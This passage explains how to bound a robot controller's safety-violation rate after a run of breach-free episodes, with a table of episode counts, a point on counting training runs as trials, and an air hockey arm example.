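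If each episode has a probability p of a breach, the chance of n independent episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a new controller has no violations in 1,000 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 0.3%. This result is therefore not enough to establish that it is safer than the air hockey arm, which had a violation rate of 0.1%.

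| Episodes without a breach | Highest rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 128, as in a CRAX evaluation | 2.3% |
| 600, as in the real arm's evaluations | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000, as in each PS2-RL task | 0.03% |

The formula assumes that the episodes are independent and represent how the robot will be used. Thousands of episodes with one policy are strong evidence about that policy but weak evidence about what the same training method will produce next time. Each training run counts as only one trial of the method. If five runs all produce a safe policy, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one.

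Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of training runs affects the precision of their scores. They trained each of their methods 20 times on eight tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score, compared with ±40% for three runs and ±22% for five. On two of the tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores.

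A low violation rate per episode can also mean several violations a day. The real air hockey arm ran 3,000 training episodes in about 24 hours. A record of 1,000 episodes without a violation can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, which at that pace would mean about nine violations a day.
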